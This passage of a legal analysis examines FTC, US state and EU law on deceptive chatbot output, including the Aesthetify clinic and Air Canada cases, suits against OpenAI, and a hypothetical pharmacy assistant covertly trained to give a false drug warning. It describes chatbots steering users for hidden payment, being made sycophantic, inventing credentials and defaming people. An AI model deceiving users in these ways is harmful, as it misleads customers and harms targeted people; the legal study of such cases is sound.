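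Air AI sold a conversational system, but the FTC's case was about income and refunds. The proposed order would ban the company and its operators from selling business opportunities. DiResta also describes a group of companies that sold an "AI-powered" advertising service called Active Listening, which supposedly targeted people using conversations their devices had overheard. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to conversations, and the companies were reselling email lists at a markup. The largest of them agreed to pay $880,000.

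In an August 2026 survey, DiResta concludes that the FTC now brings fewer cases about what AI tools can do but continues to bring cases about false claims about their abilities. None of the cases in the survey is based on the content of a chatbot's answers. The FTC did refer a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department in January 2025, but a referral is not an order. The policy statement proposed in July 2026 would extend the deception theory to hidden steering, but the FTC does not appear to have brought a case on that basis yet.

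The existing orders would help the FTC against a company that advertises its chatbot as accurate while training it to be wrong on one subject. The FTC would compare the advertisement with the product, as it did with Workado, and the case would be easier because the company knew the chatbot was inaccurate. The orders are less helpful if the company has advertised nothing specific about accuracy and the only false statements are in the chatbot's answers.

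### Supplying others with the means to deceive

The FTC came closest to regulating AI output in its case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. One of Rytr's tools wrote customer reviews from a few words of input. The FTC alleged in 2024 that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. In December 2024, Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any review-writing service.

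Rytr had not posted any false reviews itself, so the FTC relied on a doctrine called means and instrumentalities, under which a company violates Section 5 if it gives someone else the means to mislead the public. The doctrine dates back to at least a 1963 case in which the manufacturer Regina had supplied retailers with inflated list prices, which the retailers used to make their own prices look like bargains.

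A year later the FTC withdrew the order. Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* describes this as the first result of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had told the agency to review old orders that burden AI innovation. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency's two remaining commissioners accepted the doctrine but found that the complaint did not fit it. They listed three situations in which the doctrine may apply:

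- The supplier gives a seller deceptive marketing material, and the seller uses it on consumers.
- The product or service is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to violate Section 5.

The FTC said that Rytr had created no deceptive marketing material and that its tool was not inherently deceptive, because an honest customer could use it to draft a review and then edit it. It also said the records of heavy use did not show that Rytr knew of any violation, since the complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews. The commissioners dismissed a separate unfairness claim for lack of evidence of injury. They repeated an argument from Andrew Ferguson's 2024 dissent that the theory would make the makers of pencils, printers and billboards equally liable.

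The comparison with pencils is weak because nobody sells pencils specifically for writing customer reviews. The point about knowledge is stronger, because if the FTC could hold a toolmaker liable for what unknown customers might do, most companies that release a language model would be at risk. The decision is not a court ruling, and later commissioners could take a broader view of what a supplier has reason to know.

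The withdrawal did not remove liability for suppliers who know what they are building, such as a contractor who writes false training examples to a client's specification. Rytr, by contrast, sold one tool to many customers and did not know what each would do with it.

### Why the FTC often cannot recover money

Stopping a deceptive practice and refunding its victims require different legal powers. For about forty years, the FTC obtained most of its refunds in fraud cases under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to ask a federal court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section does not authorise the agency to obtain money for consumers. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the FTC called the ruling correct and asked Congress for new legislation.

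The FTC can also go to court for refunds and civil penalties if a company breaks a specific FTC rule, as opposed to the general ban in Section 5. One such rule covers sellers of business opportunities, which helps explain the large judgment against Air AI. DiResta reports another judgment, for $15.7 million, against FBA Machine, which had promised income from AI-run online shops. Victims can receive less than the amount in the court papers. FBA Machine's judgment was partly suspended because the defendants could not pay it.

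No comparable rule covers a chatbot's false statements about a medicine. The FTC would first have to win an order in its own administrative process. It could then sue for refunds under Section 19 of the Act, but would have to prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that planned a false answer would have little defence on that point, but the FTC would find it much harder to prove for an accidental error. The two proceedings could take years.

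The FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5 alone, but a company may agree to pay in a settlement, as DoNotPay did. Once a company is under an order, each further violation can cost it more than $50,000 in civil penalties.

The FTC can also sue together with a state. In April 2026 the FTC and Maryland settled with Lindsay Automotive Group, a chain of car dealerships they had accused of advertising false prices. The FTC told the Senate that over $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds, and that Maryland will administer both the refunds and a civil penalty.

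### Advertising inside answers

A company can also deceive people by hiding that a message is an advertisement. The FTC's 2015 policy covers native advertising, which means advertisements that look like news articles, independent reviews or ordinary search results. The format is deceptive if it misleads reasonable people about who is behind the message or whether it is impartial, even if every statement in the advertisement is true. The FTC generally considers this deception material because people give more weight to a recommendation they believe is independent.

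A label can cure the problem if people notice and understand it before they rely on the message. The FTC wants labels close to the material they describe, in plain words such as "Ad" or "Advertisement", and regards "Promoted" as ambiguous. Its staff wrote to search-engine companies in 2002 and 2013, telling them to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones.

These principles apply to any medium, including chatbots. In a May 2023 blog post, FTC staff wrote that people should know when an AI product steers them toward a seller because of a commercial relationship. Staff posts are not legally binding, and the FTC does not appear to have brought a case over undisclosed advertising in a chatbot's answer.

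The FTC would probably have little objection to an advertisement in a labelled box below the answer. When OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT, it promised to label advertisements clearly, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence the answers. If payments did change the answers, that promise would be a false claim about the product, and the FTC could treat it as it treated Workado's accuracy claim.

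Payment that influences the answer is harder to label. One paragraph may contain a fact, a fair comparison and a paid recommendation, and the user could not tell which is which from a general notice at the top of the page. A travel company that took money for undisclosed recommendations like those in the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues would have a serious problem under the policy, even if its assistant got every price and flight time right.

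The policy is less useful against a shop that promotes its own goods on its own website, where customers already expect some selling. The pharmacy's assistant is an intermediate case. Customers may well assume the pharmacy wants to sell its supplement, but an assistant that gives careful answers on doses and interactions looks more like a pharmacist than a sales display.

### What state law adds

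Every state has its own statute against deceptive selling, and many follow the FTC's definition. Florida's test, for instance, is nearly the same but refers to the consumer's detriment instead of materiality. The main differences are in penalties, private suits and the treatment of unfairness.

State attorneys general can usually seek civil penalties for a first violation, which the FTC generally cannot do under Section 5. In Florida the maximum is $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation. Kentucky's usual limit is $2,000, rising to $10,000 when the conduct targets people aged 60 or over. Because a chatbot can repeat the same false answer thousands of times, the total penalty depends heavily on whether a court counts each conversation as a violation.

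Unlike Section 5, most of these statutes let consumers sue, but the conditions vary. Kentucky requires that the person bought or leased something and lost money or property as a result. Arkansas requires proof that the consumer relied on the deceptive practice, and it bars most private class actions under its statute. The class action bar matters most to customers who have lost too little to sue alone, like the one who overpaid for the supplement.

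Many states also ban unfair practices, and some define them broadly. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Florida's test also covers practices that offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous". An unfairness count can help a state when a chatbot has harmed people without making a clear false claim, for example by leaving out a warning. Broad definitions also make the outcome harder to predict.

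### Kentucky, Florida and the eight-state suits

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented characters. The state alleged that the company had presented the service as safe for children while its characters exposed them to sexual material and encouraged self-harm, and that it had broken Kentucky's consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Character Technologies could point to notices telling users that the characters were not real, and it had announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with the characters. That change may limit future harm, but the company's earlier claims of safety could still have been deceptive.

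Florida's case against OpenAI is much broader. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 in Highlands County, brings ten counts against OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. Four rely on Florida's deceptive-practices statute. The others include negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance, some of which resemble claims families have brought over injuries and deaths.

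Florida begins its deception count with marketing, citing advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and manage people's health, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It says the advertisements fail to disclose that the chatbot can be wrong. As evidence of unreliability, it cites a study by European broadcasters in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. It also describes two users who reported very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to a chatbot, which advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly sent the other to emergency care.

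OpenAI can answer that it warns users on screen that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Under the FTC's approach, such a notice may not cure a misleading advertisement. It would help a company accused of selective deception much less, because users who read about occasional mistakes would not learn that the company had planned some of them.

In another part of the count, Florida alleges that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics when the chatbot uses first-person pronouns and emotive language. If a court accepts this, it will be treating the chatbot's output as the company's representation to consumers, which none of the FTC's five product cases required. That principle would probably be easier to establish in a case about a specific false statement, such as one about a medicine, because saying "I" is a general feature of the product and most users know they are talking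 to a machine.

Most of the ChatGPT errors described in the complaint are accidental. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew the chatbot often gave false or dangerous information and advertised it as reliable anyway, so the state does not need to prove that the company chose a subject on which ChatGPT would mislead people. A state that found a deliberately planted error could make a similar argument with better evidence that the company knew.

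OpenAI told PYMNTS, in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*, that it was "committed to getting this right" and had put strong protections for minors in place. It also moved the case to federal court. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported that Florida asked to have the case returned to state court. The judge sent it back in September. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims that rest on the violation of a federal law. The court also rejected complete preemption, the doctrine that a few federal statutes displace state law so fully that a state claim counts as a federal one. The ruling did not decide the merits of the case.

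On September 28 Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, and to keep minors in Florida off the service. Florida also wants to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and argues that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such restraint. The attorney general says the company cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

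The request about misrepresentation resembles an ordinary FTC order. The request to halt development has much less to do with deception. A court could bar the misrepresentation without halting development. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the suit and the motion as undecided.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana, each of which filed in its own state courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it longer, and that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety. The states want financial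 penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

The states are using a method that has worked against social-media companies. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, while only eight are suing OpenAI, all but one of them Republicans. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has built protections many competitors lack, and that it wants state policies for the whole industry.

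The allegation about agreeableness is closer to selective deception than the one about general unreliability, because it concerns a design choice that serves the company's interest in keeping users engaged. But agreeableness affects answers on every subject, and the states do not appear to allege that OpenAI designed its chatbot to give false answers on a particular subject.

### Missouri's inquiry into answers about President Trump

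Missouri has come closer than any other state to alleging deception on a chosen subject, through an inquiry rather than a lawsuit. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the state's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which someone had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey complained that chatbots had put Donald Trump last. He suggested that the companies might have violated Missouri's deceptive-practices statute by presenting biased answers as neutral fact, and he demanded internal documents on whether they had deliberately suppressed information to shape the results. Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

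Bailey was in effect accusing the companies of selective deception, since he suspected they had steered their chatbots on one subject while advertising them as objective. The evidence was thin because one question can't establish a pattern and an unwelcome answer doesn't show that anyone planned it. Ranking presidents is also largely a matter of opinion, so a court would struggle to call a particular ranking false. No lawsuit appears to have followed.

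The inquiry also put the companies under the kind of pressure that critics of the FTC's proposal call jawboning. Courts can sometimes intervene. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from investigating Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because the investigation was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

Bailey's demand for documents would have been far more reasonable in the pharmacy's case. A regulator can check a statement about a drug's safety against medical evidence, and if the chatbot keeps making an error that favours the seller's own product, the regulator has good reason to ask who wrote the training examples.

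### The pharmacy and its contractor

The FTC would have an easier case against the pharmacy than against any of the companies in its five product cases, because the pharmacy planned its false claim. The FTC could seek an injunction quickly, but unless the pharmacy settled, refunds for American buyers would probably require the longer process under Section 19.

States could seek monetary penalties sooner. If 1,000 people in Florida received the false warning and a court treated each conversation as a wilful violation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million. In Kentucky, the maximum for the same number would be $2 million, or more if the assistant had targeted older customers. Judges may impose much less. An unfairness count would also fit, since customers could not reasonably avoid an error they could not detect, and the false warning benefits only the seller.

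The FTC would have to rely on the means and instrumentalities theory against the contractor. It would have a good case under the third situation it described when it withdrew the Rytr order, because the contractor knew exactly how the pharmacy would use the assistant. The first situation may also fit, if a court regards a model trained to give a false sales message as deceptive marketing material. The second is doubtful because the assistant gives accurate advice on most questions, and the FTC now says that a product with a legitimate use is not inherently deceptive.

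The contractor would have a better defence if it had only supplied training software, or if the pharmacy had given it false evidence that the generic was dangerous. Its liability would then depend partly on what a competent contractor should have noticed. Florida's courts would probably consider the same federal decisions, because the state's statute incorporates the FTC's standards of deception.

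The base-model provider and the cloud company are much closer to Rytr's position. Their products have many honest uses, and neither company knows about the false warning. That could change if someone sent them convincing evidence of it and they continued to serve the pharmacy, since they might then have reason to know. The FTC's treatment of Rytr suggests that it would want evidence about this particular customer, rather than a general awareness that people misuse AI.

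State law would also let some deceived customers sue. A Florida customer who overpaid for the supplement could sue the pharmacy for the loss, but the statute allows the court to award legal fees to whichever side wins, which makes a small claim risky. A customer who stopped taking the drug and had a stroke could not recover for the injury under the statute, because it excludes personal injury claims.

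## When a chatbot's answer counts as the company's own statement

In a May 2026 case about a beauty clinic, a German court rejected the defence that a machine had composed the chatbot's statement and nobody at the company had seen it. The clinic's chatbot had gone wrong by accident, but a pharmacy whose chatbot lied about a drug might offer the same defence. The statute the court applied implements an EU directive, so other EU countries have much the same rule.

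### The clinic and its invented specialists

Aesthetify, a German company that sells minimally invasive beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and offered appointments. The company's managing directors are two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Neither has completed the further training German doctors need to use a specialist title.

On April 3, 2025, a user asked the chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. The user then asked which specialist title they held, and it said they were specialists in aesthetic medicine. When the user asked whether they were specialists at all, it said they were specialists in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles do not exist. Each answer ended by offering an appointment.

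A week later the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent the clinic a warning letter, asking for 260 euros for its costs and a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. The clinic switched the chatbot off immediately. It later added an instruction to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter that suppressed the German word for specialist. The clinic admitted the errors and called them a regrettable technical oversight, but it did not sign the promise or pay, and the association sued.

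In court the clinic argued that the answers were not its own acts, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human decided on any particular sentence. The clinic also said it had no reason to expect the error, since a contractor had built the chatbot using only the clinic's web pages and its answers to common questions, which contained no false claim about the directors. It added that people know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate.

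The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point on May 12, 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25). It prohibited the claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable breach, and ordered the clinic to pay the 260 euros.

### Why the clinic lost

The German Unfair Competition Act bans misleading commercial acts. A commercial act is conduct that benefits a business and is directly connected with selling its goods or services. The offers of an appointment made the connection with sales obvious. It was harder to decide whether the answers were the clinic's conduct at all.

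The Hamm court held that a company can act through a machine. It relied on a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about software that assembled contracts from customers' answers. The company behind that software had acted even though no employee looked at the individual contracts. The Hamm judges acknowledged that people had written the software's blocks of text in advance, which may not be true of a chatbot's sentences. They thought this difference didn't matter, because in both cases a company had chosen to make the program available to its customers.

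The court also found that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot, since it had stopped the false answers with one instruction and a filter. This evidence is weaker than the court suggests, because it shows that the clinic could block a subject once it knew of the problem, not that it could have guaranteed a true answer to every question. The law firm Härting points out that nobody setting up an AI assistant can foresee all its answers, so a company may learn of a violation only from the faulty output. But the court required sufficient influence over the system as a whole, which the clinic clearly had.

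The clinic wanted to be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable precautions, which is the standard for a German company that runs an online marketplace when its sellers commit violations. The court refused because the chatbot was not a third party and the violation was the clinic's own.

According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the clinic would have been responsible even if the chatbot had been programmed with only correct data. The lawyer Marian Klingebiel likewise concludes in *Liability for AI* (2026) that, under unfair competition law, a company that puts a chatbot on its site bears the risk of hallucination.

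The court added that the clinic would have lost even under the marketplace standard. People considering cosmetic treatment care about a doctor's qualifications, and the clinic itself advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it had employed. A careful business would have expected questions about qualifications and made sure before launch that the chatbot answered them correctly. This argument is narrower than the first because it would not cover an error that nobody could have predicted. The court also left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

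The court saw no basis for assuming that the public is sceptical of chatbots. It thought that many consumers especially trust a computer's answer because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted. The judges cited no survey for this view, but it fits the e-book experiment, in which few participants noticed that a chatbot was biased.

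The ruling may not be final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice on the new question of attribution. CMS listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case as "on appeal", but permission to appeal does not show that the clinic appealed. The deadline has since passed, so the judgment is now either final or under review. The Federal Court of Justice does not appear to have decided the case by early December 2026.

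### The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive

The EU rule behind the judgment is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which requires every member state to ban unfair practices by businesses toward consumers. The directive defines a commercial practice as any act, omission or statement by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Products include services and digital content.

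A misleading action gives consumers false information, or presents true information in a way likely to deceive them. It must concern a subject such as a product's risks, benefits or price, or the trader's qualifications. A misleading omission leaves out, hides or obscures information that consumers need for an informed decision. Concealing the commercial purpose of a message also counts, unless the context makes that purpose clear. A travel assistant that hid its sponsorship could break the rule without saying anything false.

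In both cases the practice must be likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, but need not be perfectly rational. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions. If a practice foreseeably affects only a group that is vulnerable because of illness, age or credulity, courts consider the average member of that group instead. Judges can often decide for themselves how consumers would understand a claim, as the Hamm court did with the specialist titles.

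A transactional decision includes whether to buy, keep or pay for a product, even if the consumer decides not to buy. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice extended the term to decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. Booking a consultation with Dr. Rick would probably qualify on this reasoning, even if the patient later declined treatment.

A chatbot's answers can fall under the directive even though it usually gives them in private and they may differ from one user to the next. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company had told one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The Court of Justice held that one mistaken statement to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the customer could have found the correct information elsewhere.

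Member states choose who enforces the rules. Germany relies heavily on lawsuits by consumer associations and competitors, while Italy has an authority that can impose fines. Penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. When national authorities act together against a cross-border infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned. Consumers must also have remedies such as compensation, though national law sets many of the conditions.

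### When the company did not know

The directive requires member states to make injunctions available without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. This is because a false claim distorts a purchase in the same way whether the seller lied or made a mistake, and an injunction only stops the claim from continuing.

Even a careful business can break the rule. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels could be booked only through it on certain dates. The hotels had promised this in contracts with penalty clauses, but had let a competitor reserve rooms without the agency's knowledge. The Court of Justice held that if an advertisement meets the test for a misleading action, nobody has to show that the trader was also careless.

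A company is in much the same position if its contractor deceives it. Suppose the pharmacy had ordered an honest assistant, but a rival drug maker had paid the contractor to secretly train it to give the false warning. The pharmacy would be a victim of the scheme, but a court could still order it to stop giving the warning because, under the Hamm court's reasoning, the assistant's answers are the pharmacy's own conduct, no matter who trained the model.

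German law also makes a business answer for violations by its employees and agents, and the Hamm court applied this rule to the clinic's IT contractor. *Trust is not enough* (Pemsel, 2026) describes a broad application of the rule by the Federal Court of Justice. A retailer had supplied product data to Google, which designed and placed advertisements for a fridge-freezer and a dishwasher without the energy label that EU law requires. The court held that Google was the retailer's agent, although Google decided how the advertisements looked and where they appeared. It considered the influence the retailer could and should have secured, rather than the influence its contract gave it. The court sent the case back because the lower court had not properly established whether the advertisements were unlawful.

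A pharmacy would therefore gain little from a contract that gave it no right to inspect the training examples. The court did distinguish Google from affiliates, who run their own websites and place advertising links there in their own interest. The developer of an open-weight model is probably closer to an affiliate than to an advertising agency, since the pharmacy has commissioned nothing from it. That might protect the pharmacy from liability for the developer as its agent, but the chatbot's answers to customers would still be the pharmacy's own statements.

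A company's lack of fault matters more when someone claims money from it. In Germany, consumers can claim damages under the Unfair Competition Act only if the business acted intentionally or negligently. A pharmacy that had tested its assistant thoroughly and missed a well-hidden falsehood would have a reasonable defence to such a claim, at least until someone told it about the problem. It might also recover its own losses from the contractor.

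### Air Canada's chatbot

A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt wanted to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow this.

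Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a "remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another.

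Moffatt received 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 for tribunal fees. The decision comes from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, so it does not bind other courts.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money as a result. The German association did not have to show any of this, because it wanted an injunction rather than compensation. A company that had tested its chatbot carefully might therefore win a case like Moffatt's but still lose one like Aesthetify's. A company that had deliberately made its chatbot give the false answer could not claim to have taken reasonable care in either case.

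As of June 2026, DLA Piper was not aware of a similar American decision. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, partly addresses the issue by preventing a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. In a California court, the pharmacy could not argue that its chatbot acted on its own, but its customers would still have to prove the rest of their case.

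### DeepSeek's warnings in Italy

In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority did not need to attribute any particular answer to DeepSeek, because the issue was whether the company had left out an important fact about its own product.

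The authority announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more immediate warnings, including in Italian. It imposed no fine and did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law, but it could fine the company up to 10 million euros for breaching the commitments.

The outcome of the DeepSeek case suggests that a regulator can get a chatbot company to change how it describes its product without proving that any user was deceived. It is a weaker precedent than a contested decision, because DeepSeek never had to test the authority's theory in court. The case was also about hallucinations, not the slanted political answers that Pan and Xu measured, and a general warning about mistakes would not disclose that slant.

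### Falsehoods that sell nothing

A false answer is not unlawful merely because it is attributed to a company. Suppose a user in Germany asks a chatbot about Liu Xiaobo and reads that he was a Japanese scientist. On the Hamm court's reasoning, the answer would be the conduct of the company that offers the chatbot. But the answer promotes no product and is unlikely to lead the user to buy anything, so the directive does not cover it.

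German courts make a similar distinction for the press. OLG Nürnberg's *Geschäftliche Handlung eines Presseunternehmens bei werblichem Überschuss einer Berichterstattung über bestimmte Geschäftsbetriebe* (2026) concerned a news portal's reports about businesses such as restaurants. The court held that such a report is a commercial act in the portal's own interest only in exceptional cases, for instance when it reads too much like an advertisement. A chatbot company may not have the same freedom as a newspaper, but the comparison suggests that a court would need more than a false answer and a profit-making company to find a commercial act.

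The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, does not clearly fill the gap. Its Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that manipulate users. OLG Bamberg's *Zeitlich befristete Angebotswerbung mit Countdown und zusätzlichen Kaufaufforderungen* (2026) explains that the article does not apply where the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does. In dealings with consumers, Article 25 therefore mainly covers conduct that does not directly promote the company's own sales. Political deception seems to fit that description, but the article could still fail to cover it when a chatbot is involved, because a false sentence is not an interface and many chatbots may not be online platforms in the legal sense.

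A regulator could instead treat the chatbot as the product and argue, as the FTC does in its 2026 proposal, that hidden steering misleads users about what they are getting. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive supports this to some extent, because it treats continuing to use a service as a possible transactional decision and covers services that people get in exchange for their data. The regulator would still have to show that the steering was likely to affect the average user's choice of chatbot. This would be easier for a paid research tool than for a free chatbot that people mostly use for recipes. Even if the regulator won, the company might only have to change its advertising or disclose the steering.

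The subject of an answer does not by itself determine whether the company is liable. If a carmaker's assistant falsely denied that the company had ever cheated on emissions tests, the statement would be about history but could easily influence a buyer. Falsehoods about other people and companies can be unlawful even if they do not influence a purchase. In a case involving such falsehoods, a regional court in Munich treated a search engine's AI summaries as the operator's own content (LG München I, 2026).

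### The pharmacy under EU law

The pharmacy has a much weaker defence than the clinic had, because it instructed its assistant to make the false claim. A person therefore decided what the assistant would say, and the error was entirely foreseeable. The claim misstates a drug's risks and promotes the pharmacy's own supplement, and it could well lead an average patient to choose that supplement.

If the assistant also falsely said that the supplement cured high blood pressure, that claim would be on the directive's list of practices that are always unfair, so a court would not need to consider its effect on the average consumer. If the assistant merely left out the generic, the outcome would depend on what the customer had asked, much as under Section 5.

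A German consumer association could seek an injunction after a single test conversation, before anyone had bought the supplement or fallen ill. In Italy, the authority could impose a fine of up to 10 million euros. If several countries acted together and the pharmacy's annual turnover in those countries was 100 million euros, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4 million euros.

The customer who overpaid by 40 euros could claim damages in Germany, since the pharmacy acted deliberately. German law also allows qualified associations to seek redress for large groups of consumers, which suits losses this small. The directive is harder to apply to the customer who had the stroke. Deciding not to buy more of the generic is a transactional decision, but deciding to stop taking tablets already at home may not be. A claim for that injury would fit better under product liability or ordinary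 negligence law.

The contractor could also face an injunction in Germany, where courts can issue one against someone who knowingly helps another business break the Unfair Competition Act. The base-model provider and the cloud company are much harder to hold liable, because neither made the false claim or knew of it.

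## False statements about a targeted person or company

A company can also make its chatbot mislead users about someone else, such as a critic, a rival or a campaign group. The target may never have used the chatbot, so laws that protect the company's customers are of little help. The main remedy is a defamation claim, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. American courts consider what the company knew or should have known, but German courts can order it to stop regardless.

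### Defamation and fault in US law

Each American state has its own defamation law, but the basic elements are similar. In Delaware, as Judge Meghan Adams set out in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party who would understand it as defamatory, and cause injury. Lawyers say a company has "published" a statement once it reaches even one third party.

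The statement must also be false, and a harsh opinion is generally lawful unless it implies a false fact. Donald Trump would have had a poor basis for a defamation suit over the chatbots that ranked him last on antisemitism, but a much better one if they had invented a criminal conviction for him.

The First Amendment also requires proof of fault. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, hating someone is not actual malice if the speaker honestly believes the accusation. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than civil cases normally require.

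Private persons can win a defamation suit more easily than public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court let states set a lower standard for private plaintiffs, as long as the states did not impose liability without fault. Most states chose negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care over the truth. If the subject is of public concern, however, even a private person must prove actual malice to recover punitive damages or damages that the court presumes without proof of loss.

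A plaintiff who must prove actual malice by a company has to show that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with it. This is very difficult with an ordinary hallucination, because usually nobody at the company has seen the sentence before the user does. If someone ordered the falsehood, the plaintiff can at least investigate what that person knew.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. The suit covers 22 outputs that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between August 14 and October 17 that year. Among other things, the outputs linked Starbuck to sexual assaults, the January 6 riot at the Capitol and a shooting in Nashville. Starbuck alleges that the tools invented all of this, along with news articles to support it. Google has not argued that any of the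 outputs was true.

In December 2023, Starbuck complained on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, that the company's earlier chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck posted again that month, and his lawyers wrote to Google on July 31 and August 12, 2025. Both letters predate all 22 outputs, which supports the claim that Google had been warned. But they can only have described earlier falsehoods, and the court had not seen their text.

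Google said publicly that anyone creative enough can get a misleading answer out of a chatbot. It added that most of the allegations concerned Bard errors it had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. Those errors do not explain the 22 outputs, which all date from 2025. In court, Google argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone the statements misled, as Brittain reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit* (2025).

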